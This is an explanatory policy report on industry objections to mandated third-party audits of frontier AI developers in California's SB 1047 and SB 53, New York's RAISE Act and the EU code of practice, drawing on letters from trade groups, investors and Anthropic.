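# Arguments AI developers made against mandated third-party audits in 2024–2025 legislation

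## What outside audits of AI developers are, and who argued about them

In a third-party audit of an AI developer, an independent body checks whether the company has complied with the law or with its own written safety rules. In 2024 and 2025, lawmakers in California and New York tried to require such audits of the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Over the same period, experts drafting a code of practice for the European Union proposed that outsiders test these systems before release. Developers, their trade associations and their investors objected. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed one of the American bills, SB 1047. The other two, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, became law without an audit requirement. The European code kept outside testing, with exceptions.

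All four texts were concerned with catastrophic risks, such as an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon or one that its developer can no longer control. The American bills defined these "frontier" models mainly by the computation used to train them, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 1047* (2024), estimated that this was roughly ten times the computing power used for any model then in existence. A company above the threshold counted as a large developer, though some versions also set a minimum for its spending or revenue. Such a company would need a safety protocol, a written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. Twelve companies had already published one by May 2025, according to Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*.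 Outsiders often could not tell whether the companies followed their protocols.

### Three outsiders at one company

Tamarack, an invented company, trains frontier models. In its safety protocol, it promises that staff will test before each release whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, that a named executive will sign off on the results, and that no more than forty employees will have access to the model's weights. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds, so copying them effectively copies the model.

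An auditor checks whether Tamarack kept these promises. She reads the board minutes and the internal test report, looks for the executive's approval in the email record, and compares the access logs with the list of forty. She also interviews the staff who ran the weapons test, because the paperwork can be complete even if the test was a formality. She doesn't need to rerun the test and has little reason to access the weights.

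An auditor's level of access can vary a great deal. Homewood and colleagues rate organisation charts as low in confidentiality, board minutes and staff interviews as medium, and system logs, test results and model weights as high. Their minimal compliance review uses only charts, minutes and similar sources, while their most thorough one extends to the technical systems. The objection that an audit would expose secrets is much stronger against the thorough version.

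An external evaluator would examine the model itself rather than the minutes. He would learn something about what the model can do, but not whether the executive signed. He sends the model questions, perhaps with some of its safeguards off, and measures whether the answers would help the novice. A simple test requires only the access any paying customer has, but a deeper one may require examining the model's internal workings and, in some cases, controlled access to the weights.

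Under a reporting duty, Tamarack writes documents for the public or an official to read, but those readers don't meet its staff or test its models. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the July 2025 version of the bill would have required Tamarack to publish its protocol, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state's Attorney General within 15 days if someone stole its weights. Tamarack could have redacted passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it described the reason and kept the full text for five years.

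If Tamarack had promised very little, it could pass the audit easily. Checking compliance doesn't establish whether a protocol is good enough to contain the danger, which Homewood and colleagues call adequacy. Vague promises cause a related problem, since an auditor cannot check a sentence that would fit almost any conduct. The California committee anticipated this problem, and its 2025 audit clause required auditors to list the places where a protocol was too unclear to judge.

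People in the debate did not keep these terms separate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "auditing" to mean that outsiders with deep access to non-public information both verify a company's claims and evaluate its systems and practices. *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025), which supports mandatory checks in the European code, describes a "third-party assessment" as a review of the company's risk management plus a series of tests on the model. In California, the expert group that Newsom convened after his veto noted that commenters on its draft report sometimes said "audits" when they meant evaluations. An objection to "audits" from these years could therefore be aimed at outside review of a company's records, outside testing of its models, or both.

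### Secrecy and security

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Tamarack's trade secrets might include the mix of data it trains on, a technique that halves its training costs, or the date of its next release.

Under the second half of the definition, Tamarack would lose its trade secret if it posted the technique on its website. It would keep the secret if it showed the technique to an auditor under a nondisclosure agreement, because the agreement counts as a reasonable step. In principle, a duty to publish therefore threatens trade secrets more than an audit does.

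The worry about audits has some basis, though, because information could spill over between AI companies that share an auditor, as Brundage and colleagues point out. With few qualified firms available, the same person may well audit one developer and then its closest rival a month later. Brundage and colleagues propose borrowing methods from company mergers, where "clean teams" study confidential files and stay out of any decision in which that knowledge would create a conflict of interest.

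The security objection is that disclosure would help attackers, whether or not it helps competitors. A description of how Tamarack guards its weights would be of little use to a rival, but it could help a thief steal them. Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold some details of their work on chemical and biological threats to prevent misuse.

The security and confidentiality arguments both appear in the letter that the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) and allied trade groups sent about SB 53, which the Assembly Committee reprinted. Security has its own heading, and the groups compared the bill's disclosure rules to a bank posting its camera locations and guard routines online. Confidentiality gets one sentence in a list near the end, where the groups asked that companies be allowed to redact other proprietary information as well as trade secrets. Counting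 the two arguments together would greatly overstate the letter's emphasis on confidentiality. Both passages are about what a company must publish, and neither mentions an audit.

Other letters are harder to classify because they raise both commercial and security concerns. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, wrote that the transparency reports required by the same bill would make developers lose their competitive edge and show malicious actors where models were weak. Some information, such as model weights, raises both concerns because either a competitor or a terrorist could use it if it were stolen.

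An audit can create a security risk because the auditor could leak or lose sensitive material. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that traced 247 security incidents at public firms between 2000 and 2020 to third parties. That figure isn't specific to auditors, so it is weak evidence about them. Homewood and colleagues also observe that banks and cloud providers routinely bring in outside security reviewers, who find vulnerabilities the companies had missed.

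### The other objections

The June 2024 version of SB 1047 allowed civil penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of developing a model, excluding labour, and up to 30 percent for later violations. In a letter that the Assembly Committee reprinted, CalChamber and its allies complained that developers would be liable for failing to foresee and block other people's harmful uses of their models.

One argument against mandated audits is that they harm innovation, because compliance takes money and attention away from research or drives research out of the state. Homewood and colleagues list the costs of an audit as reviewers' fees, management time and lawyers to supervise the release of documents, and they note that some of these costs stay the same however small the company is. Soder and Oueslati reply that the expense is minimal for the handful of companies that spend millions or billions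 on training.

Objections to regulatory scope concern who and what a law covers. CalChamber's coalition argued in 2025 that a developer's size is a poor guide to the danger of its models, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a smaller firm with comparable systems. The coalition also objected to vagueness in SB 53, which used three overlapping terms, "catastrophic risk", "critical safety incident" and "dangerous capability", where the coalition wanted one clear standard. Other objections concerned which level of government should act. A company that opposes a rule in California may accept the same rule from Congress, because it would then answer to one regulator instead of fifty.

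Of these complaints, only the shortage of qualified auditors is always about outside checks. Homewood and colleagues compared the candidates and found that no single type of firm has everything the job needs. The big accounting firms know how to run a compliance review but know little about frontier AI, and the reverse is true of specialist testers such as METR and Apollo Research. Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing the two.

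Supporters of mandatory audits accepted that the market was young but disagreed about whether to delay the requirement. The Assembly Committee delayed its audit requirement until 2030 so that an industry could grow. Soder and Oueslati wanted the European requirement to apply at once, with an exemption only for a company that had searched for four weeks and found no qualified assessor. They argued against waiting for the market to grow because the requirement itself would bring in new assessors.

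Every other objection, trade secrecy included, can be made against a bill with no audit in it.

### Who was speaking

The best evidence of what a developer thought is a letter or statement in its own name, because the company chose the words and can be held to them. Such documents are still lobbying, though, and a company may lead with the argument it expects to work.

Much of the opposition came from trade groups rather than from AI developers themselves. CalChamber represents California businesses of every kind. TechNet, the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), Chamber of Progress and BSA The Software Alliance represent technology companies, including large AI developers. The Assembly Committee's analysis of June 2024 lists nineteen registered opponents of SB 1047, including the California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association. No frontier developer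 appears on that list or on the committee's July 2025 list of opponents of SB 53.

A trade group's letter is weaker evidence about any one developer because the members disagree and the letter does not show who wanted what. It may include an argument because one company insisted on it and the rest didn't mind, or omit one because two members were on opposite sides. CalChamber's coalition came close to admitting this in its 2025 letter on SB 53, where it used a heading that referred to "areas of competing viewpoints in industry" and warned the legislature against giving some companies an advantage. A developer can also let its trade group make an unpopular argument without attaching its own name.

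Investors were a third group in this debate. The best known was Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that funds AI start-ups. Auditors would never read the firm's own files, so its trade secrets were not at risk. It was concerned with how regulation would affect the companies it funded, many of which were too small for these bills to cover directly.

### Opposing a bill and opposing its audit

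Interest groups in California can register as opposed to a bill or as "oppose unless amended", which means they will drop their opposition if the bill's author makes the changes they request. BSA registered as "oppose unless amended" on SB 1047 in June 2024, and CalChamber, TechNet and CCIA did the same on SB 53 a year later. Neither position shows what a group thought of audits in particular.

Opponents' objections to a bill often can't be counted as objections to mandatory audits, because the opponents were responding to a version that didn't require audits. Before its June 2024 hearing, SB 1047 had only an optional scheme for accrediting auditors, and the committee's amendments made audits mandatory. In the passages from their letters included in the committee's analysis, opponents object to liability, vagueness, cost and the effect on competition, but don't mention audits. Similarly,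 CalChamber's coalition was responding to the 8 July 2025 text of SB 53, which had no audit requirement. The committee proposed one in its analysis for the 16 July hearing.

The committee's analysis mistakenly attributes an audit requirement to New York's RAISE Act, which had just passed. It cites "Amendment A", an earlier print of the bill. The version that both houses passed in June no longer included that requirement.

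A company can also support audits but oppose laws that require them. Homewood and colleagues report that by May 2025, Anthropic and the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 had promised to commission outside reviews of whether they followed their own protocols. A company that volunteers for a review can choose the reviewer, decide how much to show and keep the findings private. It may lose some or all of that control under a mandate.

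| Text | First proposed | Outside check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | February 2024 | Mandatory audit from the June 2024 amendments onward | Veto, September 2024 |
| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (EU) | November 2024 (first draft) | External evaluation in the drafts and, with exceptions, in the final code | Final text, July 2025; companies choose whether to sign |
| SB 53 (California) | January 2025; safety rules from July 2025 | Audit in the July 2025 amendments, with a 2030 start; gone by September 2025 | Law, September 2025 |
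| RAISE Act (New York) | March 2025 | Audit in an early print; absent from the version that passed in June 2025 | Law, December 2025 |

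## SB 1047: the audit clause and the objections of trade groups and investors

Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) lists twelve versions of the bill, the last from September. The eighth, printed on 20 June, was the first to make an outside audit mandatory.

### From an option to an annual duty

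The 5 June version of the bill required developers to audit whether they were following their safety protocols, using third parties "as appropriate". A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would accredit auditors, but developers would not have to hire one.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed amendments for its 18 June hearing that would have required developers, from 1 January 2028, to get a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a "covered model". The bill used this term for a frontier model that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. Wiener accepted the change at the hearing, according to the transcript CalMatters published. Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024) records that eight members voted for the amended bill, none voted against it, and the three Republicans did not vote.

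Under that version, an auditor could have stopped a release by refusing the certificate, and the state would have decided who could be an auditor. Yet the committee wrote in the same analysis that the bill created no state licensing regime. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) told the two investment firms on 1 July that developers would need no permission or licence from the government to release a model. Both statements are narrowly defensible because the auditor would have been a private firm. Opponents had an obvious argument that the certificate amounted to a licence, but none of the groups discussed below made it in the letters and excerpts covered here.

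The clause soon changed again. On 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) quoted a duty to "retain a third-party auditor", so the wording must have been in print before the August amendments. The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required developers to hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2026. This requirement began two years earlier than in the June version, but an auditor who found violations could no longer block a release.

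The auditor would have checked whether the developer had met its duties under the bill. Before training, these duties included protecting the model against theft, being able to shut it down, writing a safety protocol and putting senior staff in charge of compliance. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", meaning mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain causes, or comparably grave harm. It also had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

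Several of these duties depended on whether the developer had taken "reasonable care" or whether a risk was "unreasonable". The auditor at Tamarack, the invented company described earlier, only had to check whether staff had kept their promises. An SB 1047 auditor would also have had to judge whether the precautions were good enough.

The auditor's report would have assessed the company's steps to comply and its internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of compliance had real authority. It would also have listed any violations and recommended improvements. The bill gave the auditor access to unredacted material where needed and required the lead auditor to sign the results. The company would then have had to publish a redacted copy of the report and show the Attorney General the full version on request.

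The bill would have required developers to hire auditors from 1 January 2026, but it gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2027 to issue binding rules for audits. For up to a year, auditors in a field that barely existed would have had only "best practices for auditors" to follow.

### The objections, by date

The CalChamber coalition first wrote to the legislature on 26 March, in a letter that CCIA (2024) published. Its eight signatories first complained that the bill was vague. They said developers could not tell which models it covered and had to rule out hazardous capabilities before training a model, although they could test for them only by training it. The signatories then objected to liability and, last, argued that federal rules were needed.

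A second letter, dated 8 May and published by the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), kept those headings in the same order. Before them, the coalition, now ten groups, added a new complaint that recent amendments had changed the bill's terminology but not its policy. Neither letter mentions outside audits, which the bill did not yet require.

The May letter briefly raises secrecy as part of a complaint about the new regulator. The groups asked how the Frontier Model Division would store what developers sent it, and suggested that companies keep the documents themselves. They warned that without strong protection for proprietary information, developers would probably move their training out of California. The passage concerns files held by the state, and the coalition's August and September documents don't repeat it.

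Chamber of Progress made a different argument in June, predicting that SB 1047 would entrench the largest AI companies because it treated models built on theirs more leniently than models newcomers trained from scratch. The bill at the time did exempt derivative models from most of its requirements. The Assembly committee made developers responsible for the derivatives they controlled in the same round of amendments that made audits mandatory.

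The dispute between Wiener and the investors became personal over the summer, and Wiener told Fortune (2024) that he hadn't appreciated "how toxic the division is". Y Combinator, a start-up incubator, had gathered support from more than 140 companies for an open letter, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. Wiener answered Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz in a letter of 1 July, and Andreessen Horowitz replied on 2 August.

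That reply contains the only objection to the audit clause in any of these documents. Andreessen Horowitz raised it under the heading of civil liability, in a list of expensive duties. The firm argued that audits would be hard for both auditors and companies because AI safety has no standard measures, and that a requirement a large company could absorb would burden a start-up. It added that the bill did not protect the confidential information in "these reports", so a competitor or a bad actor could get it through a public records request.

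The point about standards was good, and the gap in the final timetable supports it. The point about start-ups is weaker, because the audit applied only to developers of covered models. The August amendments addressed the third point by exempting from California's public records law the protocols and audit reports that the Attorney General received.

On 22 August, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the governor to veto the bill if it passed (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024). The next day, the CalChamber coalition urged legislators to vote no in the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert*. The coalition then asked for a veto on 6 September, in a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and thirteen other groups. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched with more than fifty other organisations, also published a short statement supporting a veto.

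| Date in 2024 | Document | Version in print | Order of arguments | Mentions outside audits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Coalition letter published by CCIA | 20 March | Vague standards; liability, open source and penalties; federal consistency | No |
| 8 May | Coalition letter published by SIIA | 30 April | Amendments only verbal; then the March order; newer amendments | No |
| June | CalChamber, quoted by the Assembly committee | 5 June | Federal consistency; vagueness and penalties; liability; innovation | Not in the excerpts |
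| June | Chamber of Progress, quoted by the Assembly committee | 5 June | Advantage to the largest companies | Not in the excerpt |
| 2 August | Andreessen Horowitz | 3 July | Start-ups; perjury; civil liability; California's economy; vagueness; shutdown; open source | Yes, under civil liability |
| 22 August | U.S. Chamber of Commerce | 19 or 22 August | Too early; duplicates federal work; economic growth; open source and small business | No |
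| 23 August | Floor alert from the California Chamber of Commerce | 22 August | Federal approach; innovation and foreign rivals; effects on smaller firms; liability and open source; customer checks and shutdown; vagueness | No |
| 6 September | Veto request from the California Chamber of Commerce | Final | Much the same order as the floor alert | No |
| Undated, before the veto | AI Alliance | Final | Open source; start-ups' access to models; competitiveness | No |

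The coalition's silence about the audit in August and September is the hardest to interpret. By then the audit was mandatory and due to begin in sixteen months. The coalition didn't mention it, but spent a paragraph on the bill's "know your customer" rules, which required operators of large computing clusters to identify clients who might train a covered model. That suggests audits were not a high priority for the coalition.

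But the coalition was also reusing old material. Both late documents quoted a rule about whether a customer intends "to deploy a covered model", although the committee had changed "deploy" to "train" in June. The groups may have left audits out partly because this older text predated the audit requirement. Wiener's letter of 1 July doesn't mention audits either.

### Liability for what strangers do

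SB 1047's duties extended to "covered model derivatives". The June version of the bill counted a fine-tuned (further trained) copy of a covered model as a derivative unless the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, in which case whoever fine-tuned it would have become the responsible developer. Suppose a company published the weights of a covered model, a stranger fine-tuned it below that threshold on pathogen data the company had deliberately left out, and someone else used the result to kill people. The company might have had to answer for both acts, even though it had no part in either.

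In August and September, the coalition similarly compared the developer to an engine designer who must guarantee that nobody will ever build a dangerous car around the engine.

The best evidence for this argument comes from the Assembly committee, which supported the bill. Its staff noted that the original developer remained responsible for a modified model until someone had added nearly a third of the original computation. They compared this threshold with the amount of fine-tuning needed to change a model. According to leaked figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. OpenAI reported that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one 65-millionth of GPT-4's training data. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety across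 such a wide range of modifications, and it proposed letting the Frontier Model Division revise the threshold from 2027.

Until August, the bill also required a senior officer to certify, under penalty of perjury, what critical harms a model might reasonably cause and how likely the safety protocol was to fail. Y Combinator claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener replied that perjury requires a deliberate lie, so a wrong prediction made in good faith would not count.

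Andreessen Horowitz largely conceded the legal point by describing the California standard as wilfulness plus knowledge of the facts. Its better argument was that officers who had to swear to something as imprecise as a future risk would let their lawyers list every conceivable danger, so the state would learn very little from the certificates. The August amendments replaced the sworn certificate with an ordinary signed statement.

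The final bill kept the maximum civil penalties at 10 percent for a first violation and 30 percent for any later one, but based them on the cost of the computing power used in training. A company that spent $100 million on that computing power could have owed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a second. The earlier formula also counted other development costs, so if the company had spent another $20 million on data, its first penalty could have reached $12 million.

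These percentages would have applied only if the violation hurt or killed someone, damaged property, involved theft or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A company that skipped its annual audit without any of these consequences would have risked a court order and legal costs.

The bill also let the Attorney General seek damages, including punitive damages, without a cap. These could have exceeded the percentage-based penalties. If a model enabled a cyberattack that caused $500 million in damage, a claim for that loss would have been fifty times the $10 million penalty.

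### How the liability argument holds up

The coalition's engine comparison is wrong in saying that designers must "guarantee" safety and are "automatically" liable. SB 1047 did not require a guarantee. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out in *Lies and deception* that earlier versions required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean certainty. The August amendments lowered the standard to reasonable care. A court would have decided whether a developer met that standard by considering the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, and how the protocol compared with those of similar developers.

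The final text excluded liability for harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It also excluded liability for harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the danger.

The bill's final text may not have covered the coalition's example of a stranger fine-tuning a model on a small set of pathogen data. Read literally, the text counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, and the stranger would spend far less. This looks like a drafting mistake. Either way, the developer had to consider how others might modify the original model.

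Wiener's main defence was that developers already faced this risk. Under ordinary tort law, anyone harmed by a model can sue its developer, whatever the model cost. SB 1047 gave its new power to sue only to the Attorney General. Andreessen Horowitz answered that software developers' liability is limited in practice, because their contracts with users tend to bar negligence claims for purely financial loss. That limit would matter to a business whose software failed, but it has little bearing on the victims of a biological weapon, who never signed a contract with the developer.

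Wiener exaggerated how narrow the bill was. He wrote that the state could sue only if a developer had neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe had then occurred. According to the committee's summary from two weeks earlier, the state could also sue over an imminent threat. Under the final text, property damage of any size could trigger the percentage penalty. The bill also left existing tort law in place, so developers would have faced the new liability in addition to what they already had.

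The coalition's better question, asked in both late documents, was whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if the developer couldn't rule out misuse by others. The answer is very probably yes, since reasonable care has never meant removing all risk. But no court had applied that standard to a frontier model, so a company deciding whether to publish one would have had no precedent to rely on.

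### Open source

A company that offers its model through a website can watch for misuse and cut off a user, but it can do neither once it has published the weights. Open-source developers therefore objected most to the requirement that they be able to shut a model down, which the coalition and Andreessen Horowitz called a "kill switch".

The Assembly committee narrowed this duty in June so that it covered derivatives only while the developer controlled them. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that the definition still listed covered models themselves without mentioning control. This omission mattered less than the firm suggested, because the bill classed even an unmodified copy as a derivative, so the duty already excluded copies the developer did not control. The August amendments added the missing reference to control.

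In March, the coalition had also complained that reporting safety incidents would force developers to monitor everyone who used an open model. The final bill required reports only on the model and on derivatives the developer controlled.

The rule on release was harder to fix. It barred developers from releasing a covered model if the model, or a derivative of it, posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This did not ban open-source AI, as Wiener rightly said, but a model that was lawful on a company's website, behind safeguards, could have been unlawful as a download, because anyone could then strip the safeguards out. None of the amendments changed that. Supporters could reply that the downloadable version is more dangerous. The AI Alliance and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce were concerned about the cost to start-ups, which build on open models because they can't afford to train their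 own.

The bill might not have applied to any model right away. Wiener wrote in July that no publicly released model had reached the threshold of 10^26 operations. Andreessen Horowitz claimed that at least three models already exceeded the bill's threshold: Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and probably GPT-4. But it used the figure of 3 × 10^25, which applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered.

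The firm made a similar mistake about start-ups. It argued that they would exceed the $100 million threshold because many had raised more than that from investors, but the threshold concerned the computing cost of a single model. The firm also wrote that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model in any way, although the bill defined a developer as someone who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one on a very large scale.

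### Relocation and federal rules

In August, CalChamber published an economic analysis by the consultancy Encina Advisors (2024). Citing Forbes, the consultants noted that California had 32 of the 50 most promising private AI companies, and that these had received 91.1 percent of the funding. They argued that moving to another state could be attractive because other technology centres already existed and moving there would cost less than moving overseas.

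Wiener answered that leaving California wouldn't help developers avoid the bill, because it applied to any developer doing business in the state. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that the bill contained no such wording, and the final definition of a developer doesn't mention California. The firm concluded from this that the bill unconstitutionally burdened interstate commerce and also that developers could escape its burdens by moving out of state, two claims that are hard to reconcile.

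The firm cited Tesla's and HP's moves to Texas as evidence that regulation drives companies away. Wiener's counterexample was San Francisco's technology industry, which had recovered despite California's strict privacy law. Neither example shows how an AI developer would have responded to an annual audit or a safety protocol.

The coalition argued for federal rules partly because of timing. In March, it urged California to let the U.S. AI Safety Institute finish its work first, since the bill required developers to follow guidance that was not yet settled. That complaint was fair about the early versions, but the June amendments only required developers to consider such guidance. *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply to members of Congress who opposed the bill, made this point and added that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had published detailed guidance in July.

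The coalition moved its argument for national rules from the end of its letters to the beginning as the vote approached. No amendment could have fully met that demand, because California could only pass state law.

### What the August amendments settled

Besides removing the perjury clause and lowering the standard of care, the August amendments abolished the Frontier Model Division, which the coalition had attacked since March. They moved the division's rule-making to the Government Operations Agency, under a nine-member board. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model would now become its developer only if the fine-tuning cost at least $10 million, which met Andreessen Horowitz's complaint that fine-tuning had no cost threshold. The amendments also dropped the explicit power to seek deletion of a model, although the Attorney General could still ask a court for an injunction.

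The amended bill kept the customer checks, the thresholds based on computing power, the responsibility for derivatives and the annual audit. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged on 19 August that the changes had added flexibility and clarity, but still saw "substantial problems" with the bill's underlying design.

The coalition acknowledged the change on perjury and, in its floor alert, a change to the timing of training. The committee had made the timing change in June by removing an exemption that developers had to claim before training began. This ended the coalition's complaint about testing a model that did not yet exist, but it also made every covered model subject to the full requirements.

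By then, the coalition had stopped asking for amendments and told legislators that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair the bill. When it asked Newsom for a veto, it said it would support an executive order or a new bill the following year, perhaps based on the federal safety standards, but did not say whether either could include outside audits.

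## SB 1047: what the AI companies themselves wrote, and the veto

According to *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all belonged to TechNet, one of the trade groups that opposed SB 1047. Individually, Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic went from demanding changes to cautious approval. Microsoft was officially neutral. Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI, backed the bill.

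### Meta, Google and Microsoft

Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, sent Wiener a five-page letter in June 2024. His main complaint was that the bill would hold companies to standards that didn't exist. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, he wrote that there were no benchmarks for the safety testing the bill called for, and that industry and governments were still working out which ones to use. The European Audiovisual Observatory quotes him as adding that the bill would endanger open-source models and fragment regulation.

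Meta had a commercial reason to stress open source. It publishes the weights of its Llama models, which users had downloaded more than 300 million times, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

In August, Andreessen Horowitz used a similar point against audits. Sherman didn't connect his point to auditors in any of the published quotations. The version of the bill he was discussing may not have required audits, since the version that did only appeared on 20 June.

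Google wrote that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Newsday reported that Google and Meta both said the rules should target people who use AI to do harm, rather than AI developers. Microsoft also sent lawmakers a long letter, but one of its lobbyists told Lovely that the company was neutral and would prefer a national law.

The published quotations from Meta and Google don't mention audits, outside access or trade secrets, but this is weak evidence about the full letters because reporters quote the most striking lines. The Markup reported that Meta, Google and Microsoft said little in their letters about the bill's whistleblower protections, which would have let employees take inside information to the Attorney General. A company worried mainly about leaks had good reason to oppose those protections, though doing so in public would have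 looked bad.

### Anthropic's conditions

On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill if the legislature amended it. Its main objection was to "pre-harm enforcement", which would let the state sue a developer over poor precautions before anyone had been hurt. Anthropic argued that AI safety was too new for the state to know which precautions worked. The company's own safety protocol was less than a year old. Its leaders had spent months drafting the protocol, but the company still found many ambiguities when it first applied it to a product launch.

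The company therefore objected to a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, which it said would have wide powers but no experience building frontier models.

Anthropic wanted the bill to rely on liability instead. Each developer would have to publish a protocol but could decide what to put in it. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a company failed to write, publish or follow its protocol, made false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a substandard protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

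Anthropic defended holding developers responsible for other people's misuse of their models by comparing AI with laptops. It argued that courts don't blame a laptop maker when a terrorist uses its machine to plan an attack, because the maker can't prevent it, whereas an AI developer can train its model to refuse to help. CalChamber's coalition had attacked the bill for imposing this responsibility, which Anthropic wanted to make the basis of the law.

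A commenter on the LessWrong post *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments* raised a well-known weakness of liability as a deterrent. A developer with $5 billion can pay for a $1 billion disaster, but if it contributes to a $400 billion disaster, it can cover little more than 1 percent of the damage, so the threat of paying doesn't give it enough reason to prevent one. Another commenter suggested compulsory insurance. The post itself raised the problem that courts without technical expertise might have to decide whether a protocol had been good enough. Both problems are reasons to have someone check a company's precautions beforehand.

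Anthropic's seven-page letter did not mention audits, although the bill had included an audit requirement for a month. Anthropic promised to support the bill if the legislature made all the changes it listed. Removing the audit wasn't among them, so by the letter's terms Anthropic would have supported a bill with a mandatory audit. Its proposal would also have left an auditor plenty to check, because a company like Tamarack would still have had to keep the promises in its protocol.

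One contrary claim appears in Obsolete's *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations*, which cites the AI safety researcher Michael Cohen as listing optional auditing among the things Anthropic requested but did not get. The July letter contains no such request. The closest thing is Anthropic's proposal to abolish the Frontier Model Division, which was supposed to issue guidance for auditors, without reassigning that job.

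Anthropic made several smaller requests about outside testing and confidentiality. It wanted developers to publish their protocols "redacted as appropriate" instead of filing them with the state. It warned that broad whistleblower protections could lead to complaints that leaked intellectual property. It also wanted to loosen the requirement that developers describe their tests in enough detail for outsiders to reproduce them, because companies were still changing their methods. But it wanted to fix wording that might have stopped outsiders from testing a model until someone had already tested it.

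### What Anthropic got

On 15 August, Wiener announced a round of amendments that met many of Anthropic's requests, some only in part. Calvin described the amendments in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors.

| Anthropic's request in July | The bill after the August amendments |
|---|---|
| Narrow enforcement before harm | Penalties only after harm or an imminent threat; injunctions still available for any violation |
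| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Done, but the Government Operations Agency took over its main duties |
| Consider the quality of a protocol when judging "reasonable care" | Done |
| Drop the rules on uniform pricing | Done |
| Drop references to perjury | Done |
| Exempt fine-tuning that costs less than $10 million or 10 percent of the original model, whichever is greater | Exemption below $10 million |
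| Publish redacted protocols instead of filing them with the state | Publication added; the Attorney General also gets a copy and can demand the full text |
| Replace deletion of a model's weights with secure storage | Deletion no longer named as a remedy |
| Loosen the rules on reproducible tests | Companies can specify tests before release instead of before training |
| Drop the identity checks on cloud customers | Not done |
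| Allow 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours | Not done |
| Narrow the whistleblower protections | Mostly not done; contractors can use the developer's internal reporting process |

The change to penalties went further than Anthropic had asked. In July, the company was willing to let the state punish a developer for lying about its protocol even if nobody was hurt or in danger, but the amended bill's civil penalties didn't cover such a lie. Brookings called the limit on lawsuits before harm occurs the most significant amendment and said it greatly weakened the bill's protection.

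On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that it wasn't certain. The blog Astral Codex Ten later said Anthropic had come out in support, which slightly overstates its position. Anthropic had offered formal support if legislators adopted all of its amendments, and by its own account the new text was about halfway between its proposal and the original bill.

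### Anthropic on the audit clause

Anthropic's August letter also contains the only comment on SB 1047's audit clause among the company letters and published quotations discussed here. The comment comes first in the letter's list of remaining concerns, under a heading about pre-harm enforcement still present "in auditing and GovOps" (the Government Operations Agency).

The August amendments to SB 1047 allowed the state to issue binding rules for auditors, where the earlier bill had allowed only guidance. Because auditors also had to judge "reasonable care", Anthropic worried that state officials could use the new rules to influence developers' precautions before any harm occurred.

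Suppose the agency told auditors that reasonable care included a particular weapons test, but Tamarack used another test that it thought was better. The auditor might then report a violation. As Anthropic acknowledged, Tamarack could ignore the auditor's recommendations. But the Attorney General could use her finding to ask a court for an injunction, so the state would in effect decide which test Tamarack used.

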